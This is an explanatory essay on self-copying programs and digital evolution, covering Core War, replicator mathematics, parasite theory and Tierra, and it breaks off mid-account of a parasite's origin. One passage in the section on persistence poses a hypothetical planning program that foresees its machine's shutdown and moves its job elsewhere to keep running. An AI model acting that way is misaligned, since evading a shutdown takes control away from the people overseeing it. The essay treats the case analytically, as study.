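# Digital evolution and computer worms as replicators without goals

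## What it means for a program to copy itself without having a goal

Self-replicating programs are software that copies itself when run. Researchers have bred them inside computers since the 1950s to study evolution, and by the 1980s other people had released them, on purpose or by accident, on shared disks and company machines. One of the smallest is Imp, from the 1984 programming game Core War. It consists of a single instruction, MOV 0 1, which copies the contents of its own address to the next address. The computer then runs that copy, which writes another copy one address further along. A standard Core War memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, so an Imp left alone there fills all of them in 7,999 steps. Imp has no goal of taking over the memory, though someone who watched only the memory might say it did. It doesn't count the cells it holds or test whether it has finished, and once the memory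 is full it keeps writing copies over copies.

### Copying, variation and selection

A replicator is anything, whatever it is made of, whose structure passes into copies that can give rise to further copies. In 1966 the biologist George Williams likewise defined a gene without specifying a material, as any hereditary information that selection favours or disfavours at several times the rate at which the information changes by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* quotes his definition. Program code can meet that definition as well as DNA can.

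*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) gives a minimum condition for self-replication. A bounded pattern must go through some activity of its own and produce any number of copies, each of which goes through the same activity. Spreading alone does not qualify, and the paper gives the example of red dye, which spreads throughout water although nobody would call it an organism.

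The mathematician John von Neumann asked for more than that. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949 he started from a puzzle. A machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of it, plus the equipment to carry the description out, so each generation ought to be simpler than the last. Living things plainly do not run down in this way. His answer was a design in three parts. A builder, A, takes the description of any machine X, written φ(X), and constructs X from loose parts, using up the description as it goes. A copier, B, takes a description and turns it into two. A controller, C, runs B, then runs A on one of the two descriptions, ties the other to the finished machine and cuts the pair loose. Now supply the whole assembly with a description of itself:

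$$(A+B+C)+\phi(A+B+C)$$

Von Neumann's machine, A + B + C with the description φ(A + B + C) attached, builds another A + B + C with the same description attached. A carries out the description as instructions, while B copies it without interpreting it. No single part reproduces itself, but the combination does. In this version the parent gives away its only description and can never reproduce again. Von Neumann's editor, Arthur Burks, noted that making three copies of the description instead of two fixes this.

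That second use makes inheritance possible. Suppose the machine also includes a device D that plays no part in reproduction. A random change to the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile, but a change to the description of D yields offspring that reproduce normally, carry an altered device, D′, and pass it on. Von Neumann suggested reserving the word "self-reproduction" for things capable of such heritable change, because otherwise a growing crystal would count.

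Later experiments use a simpler arrangement, in which the same text serves as both machine and description. A digital organism is a self-copying program that runs, mutates and competes inside a simulated computer. Its genome is the program's sequence of instructions, which it copies to its offspring. A mutation is a change in that sequence, such as a wrong instruction introduced during copying.

Selection is the change in a population that follows when some heritable variants leave more copies than others. What Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process comes from Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, and has three conditions:

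1. Individuals differ (variation).
2. Offspring resemble their parents in the ways that matter for reproduction (heredity).
3. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in copying success).

*Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a 1985 restatement in which the three conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. None of them involves a goal. Suppose that a memory of fixed size holds equal numbers of two programs. In each round, every copy of one program leaves three copies, every copy of the other leaves two, and random deletions remove the surplus. After ten rounds, the slower program makes up less than 2 per cent of the population, although the programs have only copied themselves.

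Imp can spread, but it has no working variants to evolve into. If its 1 is changed to a 2 and the rest of memory is empty, it copies itself two cells ahead, but the computer moves ahead only one cell, finds nothing it can execute and stops. Similarly, the computer viruses of the 1980s spread from one computer to another but did not evolve, as *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) points out.

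### Who decides what gets copied

Evolution in a computer can run with or without an explicit fitness function, which is a score, set by an experimenter, that decides which programs the system copies. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used one to evolve Core War programs. A language model wrote and rewrote the programs, a simulator ran each of them against set opponents, and the search kept the best scorer of each behavioural type. The programs that evolved against a single opponent could, as a group, beat or tie 283 of 294 programs written by human players, but any one of them beat only about 28 per cent. The score rewarded beating one opponent, and the search produced little ability beyond that. When each new program had to face all the earlier champions, the search produced programs that fought well against a wider range of opponents.

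A program's implicit fitness is its success in leaving copies, when nobody scores that success and it results only from surviving and copying in a given environment. Carvajal-Rodríguez (2026), in *Life as a Categorical Information-Handling System*, likewise defines biological fitness as a propensity to survive and reproduce in a particular environment, so a program that does well in one memory may do badly in another. In Tierra, the best-known experiment of this sort, only fast copying gave a program an advantage, according to Fortuna and colleagues. In its successor, Avida, fitness is only partly implicit, because the organisms still copy themselves but researchers can grant extra processor time to those that carry out chosen calculations.

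*From Idea to Reality* traces the oldest experiments with implicit fitness to Nils Aall Barricelli, who in 1953 worked night shifts on the computer of von Neumann's group in Princeton. He used a row of cells, each either empty or occupied by a whole number. Under the simplest rules, which he had first tried by hand on graph paper, a number n copied itself n places away at every step, and when two numbers landed in the same cell, a different number appeared there as a mutation. These rules satisfied the three Darwinian conditions, but Barricelli wrote that the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He then changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number nearby. Groups of mutually dependent numbers formed, and among them he reported parasites and mechanisms of repair. His result under the simplest rules shows that meeting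 the three conditions guarantees selection, but not that selection will produce anything of interest.

### Programs written to fight

In a second line of work, people wrote the competing programs, and there was no mutation. Victor Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories proposed a game called Darwin in August 1961. Bell Laboratories' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971) preserves the original rules. Each player's programs formed a species in a shared arena, usually of 10,000 memory locations. A program in control could probe a location, kill the occupant or claim free space for a copy of itself, but if it probed one of an enemy's protected cells, control passed to the enemy. The game ended within weeks, when Robert Morris produced a species 44 cells long that nobody could beat. It probed each enemy at a set distance from the enemy's edge, changed that distance only after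 a failure, and gave its offspring a starting distance that had worked.

Core War, which the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney introduced in *Scientific American* in May 1984, took up the idea in a simulated machine. Two programs share a circular memory and take turns running one instruction each. The machine does not distinguish code from data, so either program can overwrite the other's instructions, and a program loses when its next instruction cannot run. Players soon settled on a few strategies, which Kumar and colleagues list as bombing (scattering fatal instructions around the memory), scanning for the opponent before striking, and replication, where extra copies make a program hard to kill. In his follow-up column of March 1985, *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats*, Dewdney described a proposal from several readers that a program keep three copies of itself, so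 that the running copy could check its instructions against the other two and replace any that had gone wrong.

Raidar, one of the more elaborate early programs, kept a strip of 100 marked cells on either side of itself and checked both strips between attacks. If it found one altered, it copied itself to the far side of the damage, laid out a new strip and resumed. This behavior is hard to describe without saying that Raidar defended itself.

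### Where persistence comes from

Persistence-seeking behaviour is behaviour that makes a program or its copies last longer or spread further, whether or not the program represents that outcome. A goal is a state that a system represents and selects its actions to bring about. Raidar and Imp both show persistence-seeking behaviour, but neither has survival as a goal, because neither represents its own survival or chooses actions by their effect on it. A program can also have a goal without showing persistence-seeking behaviour. A chess program represents checkmate and picks its moves to reach it, but does nothing to stop someone from closing it.

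Persistence-seeking behaviour can enter a program in at least three ways. A programmer may write it in, as happened with Raidar, in which case any goal belongs to the people involved. Selection may retain it, because the variants that happened to last or spread are the ones still there to observe. Von Neumann said something close to this about living things, which he thought were abundant because they reproduce. Or the system may infer that lasting serves some other aim. For example, a planning program with a long calculation to finish might learn that its machine will shut down at midnight, predict that the calculation will then fail, and move the job elsewhere. To do this, it needs an aim and a prediction, but no attachment to its own existence.

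All three may look alike from outside, because in each case a program is still running when somebody expected it to stop. A record of the program's history, if anyone kept one, helps to tell them apart. If the defensive routine is in the original source code, the programmer put it there. If the routine is missing from the ancestor and appears after ten thousand generations of unsupervised copying, selection is the likely cause.

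An observer who doesn't know a program's history has to intervene to tell whether it has a goal, for example by giving the running program new information about its own survival and watching whether its behaviour changes. The planner should react at once, in a way that fits its aim. If it is told that another machine has already finished the calculation, it no longer has a reason to move. A simple evolved replicator should go on as before. If its surroundings become more dangerous, the population may change, but only over generations, as other variants take over. Barricelli's later experiments showed this kind of change. He let groups of numbers settle collisions by playing a small board game, with a string of sixteen numbers in each group serving as its strategy, and play improved in several runs. He wrote that his creatures would "learn" (the inverted commas are his).

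This test is weaker than it looks, because a program can pass it using responses that a person wrote beforehand. Raidar responds to signs of danger within a single game, and Morris's species adjusted its attack after failures, but both were following responses written in this way. A threat that neither the program's author nor its ancestors had met is a better test. If Raidar is damaged outside its marked strips, it takes no evasive action, whereas a planner that understood what the damage meant would look for another way to escape. The three origins can also overlap. Selection could in principle build a planner that represents its own survival, as it arguably has in some animals, and in that case knowing where the behaviour came from would not settle how it works.

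### Worms, viruses and the open network

Outside games and simulators, most self-copying programs are called worms or viruses. A worm is a stand-alone program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. A virus inserts copies of itself into other programs and runs when they run. Usage in the 1980s was looser. Dewdney's column includes an "Apple Worm" that only crawled through the memory of a single machine. Dewdney also describes a virus in the strict sense, written by Richard Skrenta, a high-school student in Pittsburgh. It altered the operating system on Apple disks and spread from disk to disk, reaching those of his friends and his mathematics teacher. Skrenta wrote a program to remove the virus, but it never worked as well as the virus did.

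The most instructive case in Dewdney's column is a guessing game called Animal. David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Dewdney about a company where the game was very popular. A programmer who wanted everyone to have the same version made the game copy itself into another user's directory each time somebody played it. Eventually every directory held a copy, employees who changed divisions took the game with them, and the copies began to clog the disks. The fix was a new version that copied itself twice per game and deleted itself after a set date about a year later. People wrote both versions, and the new one displaced the old because it copied itself faster. The story is second-hand, but if it happened as Clark told it, nobody had wanted a program that lasted, and the copies built up because a popular game had a convenience feature.

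Animal had no source of new variants apart from its programmers, and adding one turned out to be difficult. Frederick Stahl, another of Dewdney's correspondents, had built a small world on an IBM 650 in which creatures ate nonzero words of memory and copied themselves with occasional random errors. He gave up after a run in which a sterile mutant killed the only fertile creature. Fortuna and colleagues credit Steen Rasmussen, who modified Core War, with first adding mutation to self-replicating programs, although Barricelli had done so in 1953. They report that mutation in Rasmussen's system produced too many unstable organisms for proper experiments. Tierra succeeded a year after Rasmussen's attempt, partly because it stopped programs from writing over one another's memory.

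This kind of evolution therefore depends on someone designing a world that permits it. Cotler and colleagues prove that a simulated world can be capable of running any computation and still not allow self-replication. Designing the world also lets the experimenter set the mutation rate, record every birth and run the same history again. A closed world is also safe, which is why Kumar and colleagues chose Core War. They expect systems built on language models to fall into evolutionary arms races as they encounter one another in use, and wanted to study such races in a sandbox first.

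People set up the disks in Clark's company, and the network that the Morris worm entered in 1988, for purposes other than hosting replicators. The machines there differ, their owners want the space back, and people write programs to find and delete the copies. Simulated worlds contain no such opponents unless the experimenter adds them. A simulation that starts with a program that only copies itself can show selection producing persistence-seeking behaviour that nobody wrote, but it leaves open whether the evolved program would survive among people trying to delete it. An outbreak on a real network tests this, but usually with a program whose author wrote all of its methods for surviving.

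## What theory predicts when copying programs compete for limited resources

Once copying programs have filled a memory, a new copy can exist only if an old one goes. From then on, each variant's future depends on how fast it copies itself compared with the others. The usual mathematical description of this competition is the replicator equation, which Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derives in a few lines. Suppose that the number of copies of variant *i* grows at a rate equal to that number times *f<sub>i</sub>*, the variant's fitness. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the variant's share of the population and *f̄* is the average fitness of all the programs present, then

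$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=(f_i-\bar f)\,p_i$$

A variant's share grows while its fitness is above the average and shrinks while it is below. Random deletions that make room for new copies lower every variant's growth rate and the average by the same amount, so they cancel out.

### Two programs in a full memory

If one program doubles every 10 time units and a variant doubles every 9, the variant's copying rate is only 11 per cent higher. With unlimited room, the original would double nine times in 90 units and the variant ten times, so the ratio of variants to originals doubles every 90 units. After 900 units, that ratio has grown by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000. If the two began with equal shares, the original now holds about 0.1 per cent of the places. If the variant began as a single mutant among 1,000 programs, it now holds about half the places, and after another 900 units it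 holds nearly all of them.

With just two variants, the equation reduces to a form that *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) also gives, where *x* is the share of variant A:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=(f_A-f_B)\,x(1-x)$$

The product *x*(1 − *x*) is largest when the two variants are equally common and close to zero when either is rare. A better variant therefore spreads slowly at first, quickly when both are common, and slowly again as its rival becomes rare. In a real memory, a better variant that starts as a single mutant can be deleted at random before it copies itself. The equation leaves out such chance losses because it treats shares as continuous quantities.

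If every variant's fitness is constant, average fitness never falls. It rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, and stops rising when the fastest copier has taken over and no variance remains. This is a version of what the statistician Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. Baez shows that the result fails in general when a variant's fitness depends on which other variants are around. For example, a program that copied itself by overwriting its neighbours' half-finished copies would gain while it was rare, but once it was common its copies would ruin one another, and the memory as a whole would produce fewer working programs than before. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) describes populations that never settle but go round in a cycle, with average fitness rising and falling while its average over time stays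 the same.

### Copying errors limit the length of a program

The equation above leaves out mutation. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) reviews the standard way to add it, which splits each generation's change in average fitness into two terms. The selection term is the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, and it is never negative. The mutation term is the average change in fitness from parent to offspring. Most mutations are harmful, so this term is usually negative and can cancel the selection term.

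For a long program the second term can win outright. Let a program have *L* instructions, and let each instruction go wrong with probability *u* whenever the program copies itself. A copy is then faultless with probability (1 − *u*)<sup>*L*</sup>. If the program copies itself *s* times as fast as its faulty descendants do, it persists only if

$$s(1-u)^L>1$$

Below that value the faulty descendants multiply faster than the original can replace itself. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out this limit, the error threshold, in 1971. With one error per 1,000 instructions, about 92 per cent of the copies of an 80-instruction program are faultless, and the program persists if it copies itself just over 8 per cent faster than its mutants. At 800 instructions only 45 per cent are faultless, and the program has to copy itself more than 2.2 times as fast as its mutants. The faster program in the doubling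 example has an *s* of 10/9 over its rival. If its faulty copies ran at the rival's speed, it could keep its lead only up to a length of 105 instructions.

This was a serious puzzle for the origin of life. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* puts the maximum length at about 100 units for an error rate of 1 per cent, an optimistic guess for early molecules. A gene of that size codes for a protein of only 33 amino acids, probably too short to do much as an enzyme. Anyone running an evolution experiment on a computer can avoid the problem by lowering the error rate.

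Self-defence also brings a program closer to the threshold, because added instructions mean more copying errors. Suppose a program acquires a 100-instruction routine for detecting and repairing damage. At one error per 1,000 instructions, the routine lowers the share of faultless copies by nearly 10 per cent, so it has to raise copying success by more than 10 per cent to make up for the extra errors, and by more still to make up for the time spent copying and running it. Raidar, the Core War program with strips of marked cells, avoided these extra errors because nothing mutated it.

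Crossing the threshold need not kill the population. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, use a model with two types, in which the better type leaves three offspring and the other leaves two, but the better type loses twice as large a fraction of its offspring to mutation. When the second type loses 25 per cent and the first 50 per cent, both replace themselves at the same rate of 1.5. Beyond that point the better type disappears and the other goes on growing. Extinction comes only when the second type loses half its offspring and its replacement rate falls below 1. (A worm on a network has to meet a similar requirement, the epidemic threshold.)

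The simple formula also assumes that every error does the same harm and that no later error reverses it. Programs are often more forgiving. If half of the 800 instructions could change without effect, only the other 400 would count, and the share of copies that still worked as before would rise from 45 to 67 per cent. Tolerance of errors can therefore be worth more than speed, an effect that biologists call survival of the flattest. Harris gives a formula for it. For programs that vary in two traits, with fitness falling away from its peak *f*<sub>max</sub> in a bell curve, the long-run growth factor is

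$$\lambda=f_{\max}\,\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}$$

where *ν* is the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the square of the peak's width. A peak of height 1 that is only as wide as a typical mutation (*ν* = 1) gives a growth factor of 0.38. A peak half as high but ten times as wide gives 0.45, so the population ends up there. Bull and colleagues report that researchers had seen the effect in digital organisms and in simulated RNA, the single-stranded relative of DNA.

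### Why parasites are nearly inevitable

Some errors destroy a program's ability to copy itself. A program with such an error normally leaves no descendants unless another program's code copies it. A parasite is a program that gets copied by using the code or processor time of another program, its host.

Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argue that a population of replicators cannot stay free of parasites. Their thought experiment starts with a replicator that has two parts, a long stretch that encodes the copying machinery and a marker by which the machinery recognises what to copy. A single deletion can turn it into a parasite by removing some of the long stretch and leaving the marker intact. The shortened version can no longer make its own copying machinery, but its neighbours' machinery still copies it, and does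 so faster. If copying time is proportional to length, a parasite a third as long as its host can be copied three times in the time it takes to copy the host once.

The argument that parasites will evolve requires copying code that can copy other programs. Imp, a Core War program, is a single instruction that copies only itself, so it has no separate copying code for a parasite to use. In Tierra, programs could run one another's copying code, and parasites evolved.

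A host could protect itself by making the marker as long as the whole program, so that its copier rejected anything incomplete. Koonin and colleagues argue that this would not last either. The check costs something and brings no benefit while there are no parasites, so variants with a laxer check replace the strict ones, and parasites can enter again. Their model, with the decay rates written here as *d*, is

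$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{R^2}{1+\alpha e}\left(1-\frac{R+P/q}{K}\right)-d_R R$$

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=\frac{qPR}{1+e}\left(1-\frac{R+P/q}{K}\right)-d_P P$$

*R* and *P* are the numbers of hosts and parasites, and *K* is the room available. The first equation contains *R*<sup>2</sup> because one host has to meet another to copy it. The parasite's advantage in copying speed is *q*, the strength of the defence is *e*, and *α* sets the cost of that defence. If hosts and parasites decay at the same rate, the defence keeps out a newly arrived parasite only when

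$$\frac{1+e}{1+\alpha e}>q$$

With *e* = 5 and *α* = 0.1, for instance, the left side is 4, so the defence stops any parasite with less than a fourfold advantage, but it also cuts the hosts' own copying rate by a third. The left side can never exceed 1/*α*, which is 10 here, so no defence, however strong, stops a parasite with a tenfold advantage.

In this model, hosts and parasites cannot coexist unless the parameters balance exactly. *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* (Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues, 2018) worked through all the model's equilibria. A weak parasite dies out. An efficient one drives the hosts to extinction and then disappears too, because nothing is left to copy it. Stable coexistence arose when the parasite was limited only by the supply of hosts, and no longer by the room in the environment. A parasite newly formed by a deletion is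 usually too similar to its host to escape that environmental limit. Making the parasite more harmful to its host did not produce stable coexistence.

The journal printed its reviewers' objections to the 2017 paper along with the replies. Eric van Nimwegen, of the Biozentrum in Basel, agreed that parasite-free populations are hard to stabilise, but he thought the paper read too much like a proof, since nobody can survey every conceivable replicator. He also rejected its thermodynamic argument, in which Koonin and his co-authors traced the burden of defence to the minimum energy needed to erase information. Van Nimwegen objected that replicators use energy all the time and that there is no reason for evolution to minimise it. Koonin and his co-authors replied that they claimed no mathematical proof, and they kept the thermodynamic argument.

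For programs, van Nimwegen seems right about the physics. The designer of a simulated computer decides how much processor time a check takes, and could set it to zero. Variants with laxer checks would then gain no speed, although copying errors could still erode the check while there were no parasites to make its loss matter. "Nearly inevitable" is a fair description when programs can use each other's copying code and checks take a lot of processor time, but it is too strong for every world that somebody could build.

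### Space and compartments

Hosts and parasites can die out together because selection favors whichever variant is copied faster, even when its spread eventually leaves nothing that can copy. Well-mixed populations, in which any individual can meet any other, are especially vulnerable because a successful parasite can reach every host.

*Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) describes experiments in Stringmol, a simulated chemistry with no explicit fitness function, in which short programs bind to other programs and copy them. The first copier was hand-written and 65 instructions long, and short parasites appeared almost at once. Early runs, in which the programs were well mixed, evolved to extinction. When the researchers put the programs on a grid where each could meet only its neighbours, 12 of 20 runs died out, but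 8 were still running after two million time steps. On a grid, parasites that use up the hosts around them have nothing left to copy them, while hosts elsewhere survive.

In one surviving run, the team traced the defences instruction by instruction. The copiers first became slower, because each program now overwrote itself with its own code before copying a partner. This left the program unchanged but took time. The delay would be a handicap without parasites, but it reduces a parasite's advantage. If a host takes 60 steps to copy and a parasite takes 20, the parasite copies three times as fast. Adding 60 steps to both makes the times 120 and 80, so the parasite copies only 1.5 times as fast.

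Later copiers passed control to the partner program and copied it only if it passed control back, which short parasites lacked the code to do. New parasites that had this code soon arose from the copiers, and further checks followed, until only 323 of 5,671 reactions involved parasites. The checks then became a burden, so simpler copiers spread and parasites returned, much as Koonin and colleagues had argued. Each program only ran its instructions on whatever it had bound to, although the whole sequence looks like a population learning to protect itself and then growing careless.

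Compartments, like distance, can protect replicators from parasites. *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection* describes the stochastic corrector model, in which small groups of replicators grow inside compartments and each full compartment splits its contents at random between two daughters. Some daughters receive few parasites by chance, and those compartments do better. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* reports simulated cells in which parasites began as a quarter of all templates and had a 50 per cent copying advantage, yet nearly vanished after about 16 generations. In 2016, Matsumura and colleagues demonstrated temporary compartments in the laboratory with real molecules.

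How much spatial structure a population needs depends on its environment. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), programs compete for energy and can steal it from one another. Cooperation held up in mild conditions with or without spatial structure. When the environment distributed energy very unequally, well-mixed populations collapsed and only those with local interactions survived.

A well-mixed system may also evolve resistance to parasites if it has enough time. *Mathematical Model of Evolution of Non-Degenerate Replicator Systems* (2026) examines a ring of five replicators that help to copy one another. Two parasites destroyed the original ring, but after 30 steps of simulated evolution it withstood both. Raising the parasites' copying coefficients from 1.1 to 1.2 increased the number of steps needed to at least 55. Much therefore depends on whether the system evolves resistance before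 parasites destroy it. In a spatial population, however, Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016) found in *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation* that strong parasites indirectly promoted the evolution of better replication.

### When the fastest copier does not take over

The doubling example ends in a takeover because each program's numbers grow exponentially, with twice as many copies producing twice as many new ones. Some replicators limit their own growth. Short strands of DNA or RNA can act as templates for new strands, but a strand tends to pair up with its own copies, and a paired strand cannot be copied. As one type becomes more common, a larger share of its strands is paired, so its growth rate increases only roughly with the square root of its numbers.

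In the simplest model of such growth, a type with *z* copies produces new ones at a rate *k*√*z*, and all types lose copies at the same rate per copy. At equilibrium *k*/√*z* must be equal for every type, so numbers settle in proportion to *k*<sup>2</sup> and every type survives, a result theorists called "survival of everybody". If two types have the 10-to-9 ratio of the earlier example, the faster one ends up with 55 per cent of the population, whereas exponential growth would have given it practically all.

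In the simple model of sub-exponential replication, growth per copy becomes infinite as a type becomes rare, so no type can die out. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, modelled the pairing and separation of strands directly and found that a rare type grows at a finite rate. If that rate is lower than the rate at which the community replaces its members, the type disappears. Many types can still coexist. Raising the total number of replicators that the system can hold lets more types persist, while raising the supply of raw material usually reduces the number that persist.

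A type that does not inhibit itself grows exponentially, and at most one such type can persist. Any increase in the system's capacity goes entirely to that type, even if others copy faster. In the team's ten-type example, the exponential grower had a copying rate of 3.6, and the five self-inhibiting types that can persist beside it had rates between 4.0 and 5.0. As the system expands, those five stay at the same absolute numbers, and chance fluctuations may then remove them one by one.

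Kovács and colleagues stress that each type has to limit itself more than it limits the others for diversity to be protected, and sub-exponential growth alone is not enough. Two programs that copy themselves into one shared memory don't meet this condition, because a cell filled by either is unavailable to both. If each could use only its own kind of memory cell, they could coexist even if one copied itself faster.

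### Selection among things that do not reproduce

The theory so far assumes parents and offspring. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*. They simulated two types of unit, A and B, which never copy themselves. Instead, the surroundings produce new units, and a catastrophe wipes out every unit at regular intervals. In the baseline case, the surroundings produce both types at the same rate, but a B lasts 20 time steps and an A lasts 10. The Bs dominate after each catastrophe because they last longer.

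Although the As had shorter lives than the other type, they soon dominated once they could alter their surroundings in a way that made the production of more As more likely. These alterations survived the catastrophes that destroyed the As. When both types could do this and the As did it twice as effectively, the As' stronger effect offset the other type's longer life, and the two types ended up about equally common. Doubling the As' effect again made them the more common type. In a larger run with 100 linked sites, only one of which produced As at first, the As dominated after 20 catastrophes and had almost completely taken over after 35.

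Whether this counts as selection depends partly on the definition. Lewontin's three conditions require offspring that resemble their parents, and here there are no parents. Papale and colleagues replace heredity with what they call memory, meaning any stability in the mix of types over time, whatever maintains it. The model has no mutation, so the proportions of existing types can change but no new types can appear. It does show how a type can become common without code for copying itself. Software that never copied itself, but changed people's settings in ways that made them more likely to reinstall it, would spread in roughly this way.

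### What fitness leaves out

The replicator equation includes a program's growth rate, *f*, but not how the program achieves it. It therefore treats a program with a more efficient copying loop the same as one that predicts its own deletion and moves elsewhere, if both have the same *f*.

Two of the 2026 papers explicitly model replicators without attributing goals to them. Harris models programs that write their own successors, and treats those successors as a mechanical product of the program and the computer it runs on. He considers it unhelpful in that setting to attribute intentions to the programs. Papale and colleagues call their units agents but add that the word implies no goal or purpose. These are modelling choices, so they don't show that a copying program could not have a goal. If representing its own survival made a program copy itself 11 per cent faster, even after the time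 spent running the extra instructions, it would take over the memory as quickly as a program that gained the same speed from a shorter loop.

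## Tierra, where parasites evolved from a program that could only copy itself

In late 1989 Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware who had done fieldwork in Costa Rican rain forests, decided to breed self-copying programs in the memory of a personal computer. He planned to write them in the machine's own code and contain them physically. Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, describes a plan for metal bars over the disk drive and serial port, and a label reading "containment facility". Christopher Langton and Doyne Farmer, who studied artificial life at Los Alamos, suggested that it would be safer to simulate a computer of Ray's own design inside a real one, and write the programs in a language that only the simulated computer could run. Anyone who smuggled the programs out would have only useless data. Levy points out that, unlike the Morris worm, which had spread across the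 Internet about a year before, Ray's programs would have kept evolving after an escape, and selection would have favoured those that were hardest to remove.

Ray called his simulated computer Tierra, the Spanish for Earth. Its first run, on 3 January 1990, began with one program that could only copy itself. By Levy's account, parasites and defences against them appeared within ten minutes.

### Why ordinary machine code is a poor medium for evolution

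In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) gave three reasons for simulating the computer. Simulation is safer, real hardware goes out of date, and real machine code is brittle. Working programs make up such a small share of all possible programs that a random change to one almost always breaks it. Ray noted that this brittleness might make the safety concern moot, since code that can't evolve can't evolve into a worm nobody can remove.

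Part of the trouble is the number of different instructions. Ray put the number in Core War's language at about 10<sup>11</sup>. The language has ten kinds of instruction, but most carry one or two numbers that a mutation can also change, and he counted every combination. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, none of which carries a number. Each is encoded in five bits, and all 32 possible patterns are used, so flipping a bit always yields another legal instruction, though often a harmful one. A program has to make any number it needs. The program that starts each run makes a 4 by clearing a register (a small store inside the processor), flipping its lowest bit to get 1 and shifting the result left twice.

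Ray also got rid of numerical addresses. In most machine codes, a jump instruction gives an exact address, so one wrong bit sends the program somewhere arbitrary. In Tierra, a jump gives a pattern, which Ray called a template. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when executed and serve only as the marks 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0001 makes the computer search outward in both directions for the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern, and the program continues from the end of it. If there is no match within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the jump fails and the program moves on to its next instruction. Ray borrowed the idea from proteins, which find one another by fitting together, without coordinates. A template works wherever the code sits in memory. The search can also run past the end of one program and into the next, which later proved important.

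This design worked on the first attempt, so Ray conceded in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that he did not know which of its features were essential.

### The soup, the slicer and the reaper

The programs run in a block of memory that Ray called the soup, which usually has room for 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies one stretch of memory and can reserve a second for an offspring. No other program can write to either stretch, but any program can read and run the code there. Ray compared this arrangement to a semi-permeable cell membrane.

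Every program has its own simulated processor, and a routine called the slicer runs the processors in turn for a short slice of time each. The experimenter chooses how the slice depends on the program's size, by setting the power *p* in

$$\text{slice}\propto(\text{size})^{p}$$

If *p* is 0, every program gets the same amount of time, so a short program finishes copying itself sooner than a long one and selection favours shortness. If *p* is 1, a program twice as long gets twice the time, and length alone makes no difference. If *p* is above 1, selection favours long programs.

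A second routine, the reaper, starts killing programs once they fill a set share of the soup, typically 80 per cent. It holds them in a queue, with newborns at the bottom, and kills the program at the top. A program can move up a place when it executes an instruction that fails, and down a place when it succeeds at either of two instructions that are hard to execute without error. Defective programs therefore tend to die earlier than sound ones, whose risk of death still rises with age. When the reaper kills a program, it takes back the program's memory and processor, but the code stays in the soup until another program writes over it.

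Mutations have three sources. The simulator flips a random bit somewhere in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions it executes. It flips another for about every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that the programs copy. It occasionally executes an instruction slightly wrong, for example by adding 2 instead of 1.

### One copying cycle

The ancestor, the program that starts a run, is 80 instructions long. Ray wrote it to debug the simulator and gave it no ability except copying itself. Forty-eight of its instructions are the 0s and 1s that make up its templates.

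The ancestor first measures itself. It searches backward for the template 1111, which marks its beginning, and forward for 1110, which marks its end, then subtracts one address from the other to get its size. Next it allocates a block of memory for 80 instructions and calls its copy procedure, which starts at the template 1100. The procedure runs a loop that copies one instruction into the new block and subtracts 1 from a counter that started at 80. If the counter has reached zero, the loop ends. Otherwise, it advances the source and destination addresses by one and repeats. Each pass executes ten instructions, so copying accounts for about 800 of the 839 that the replication cycle needs.

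A "divide" instruction then gives the offspring its own processor and ends the parent's write access to the new block. The parent then allocates another block. Because it doesn't measure itself again, each later offspring takes only 813 instructions to produce.

Ray's laptop executed about 12 million of these instructions an hour. At that speed, the ancestor's descendants filled the soup to the 80 per cent mark in roughly two minutes, when it held about 375 programs. From then on, a program usually had one offspring before the reaper killed it.

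### How one flipped bit made a parasite

The template 1100, which marks the copy procedure, occupies instructions 40 to 43, counting from 0. If a mutation flips the lowest bit of instruction 42, the template becomes 1110, the pattern that marks the end of the program. When the mutant searches forward for its end, it finds this false marker first and calculates its size as 45. It allocates a block of 45 instructions and copies instructions 0 to 44 into it. The copying loop starts at instruction 47, so the offspring lacks it.

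Ray named this offspring 45aaa. The number gives a genotype's length and the letters record the order of discovery, which makes the ancestor 80aaa.

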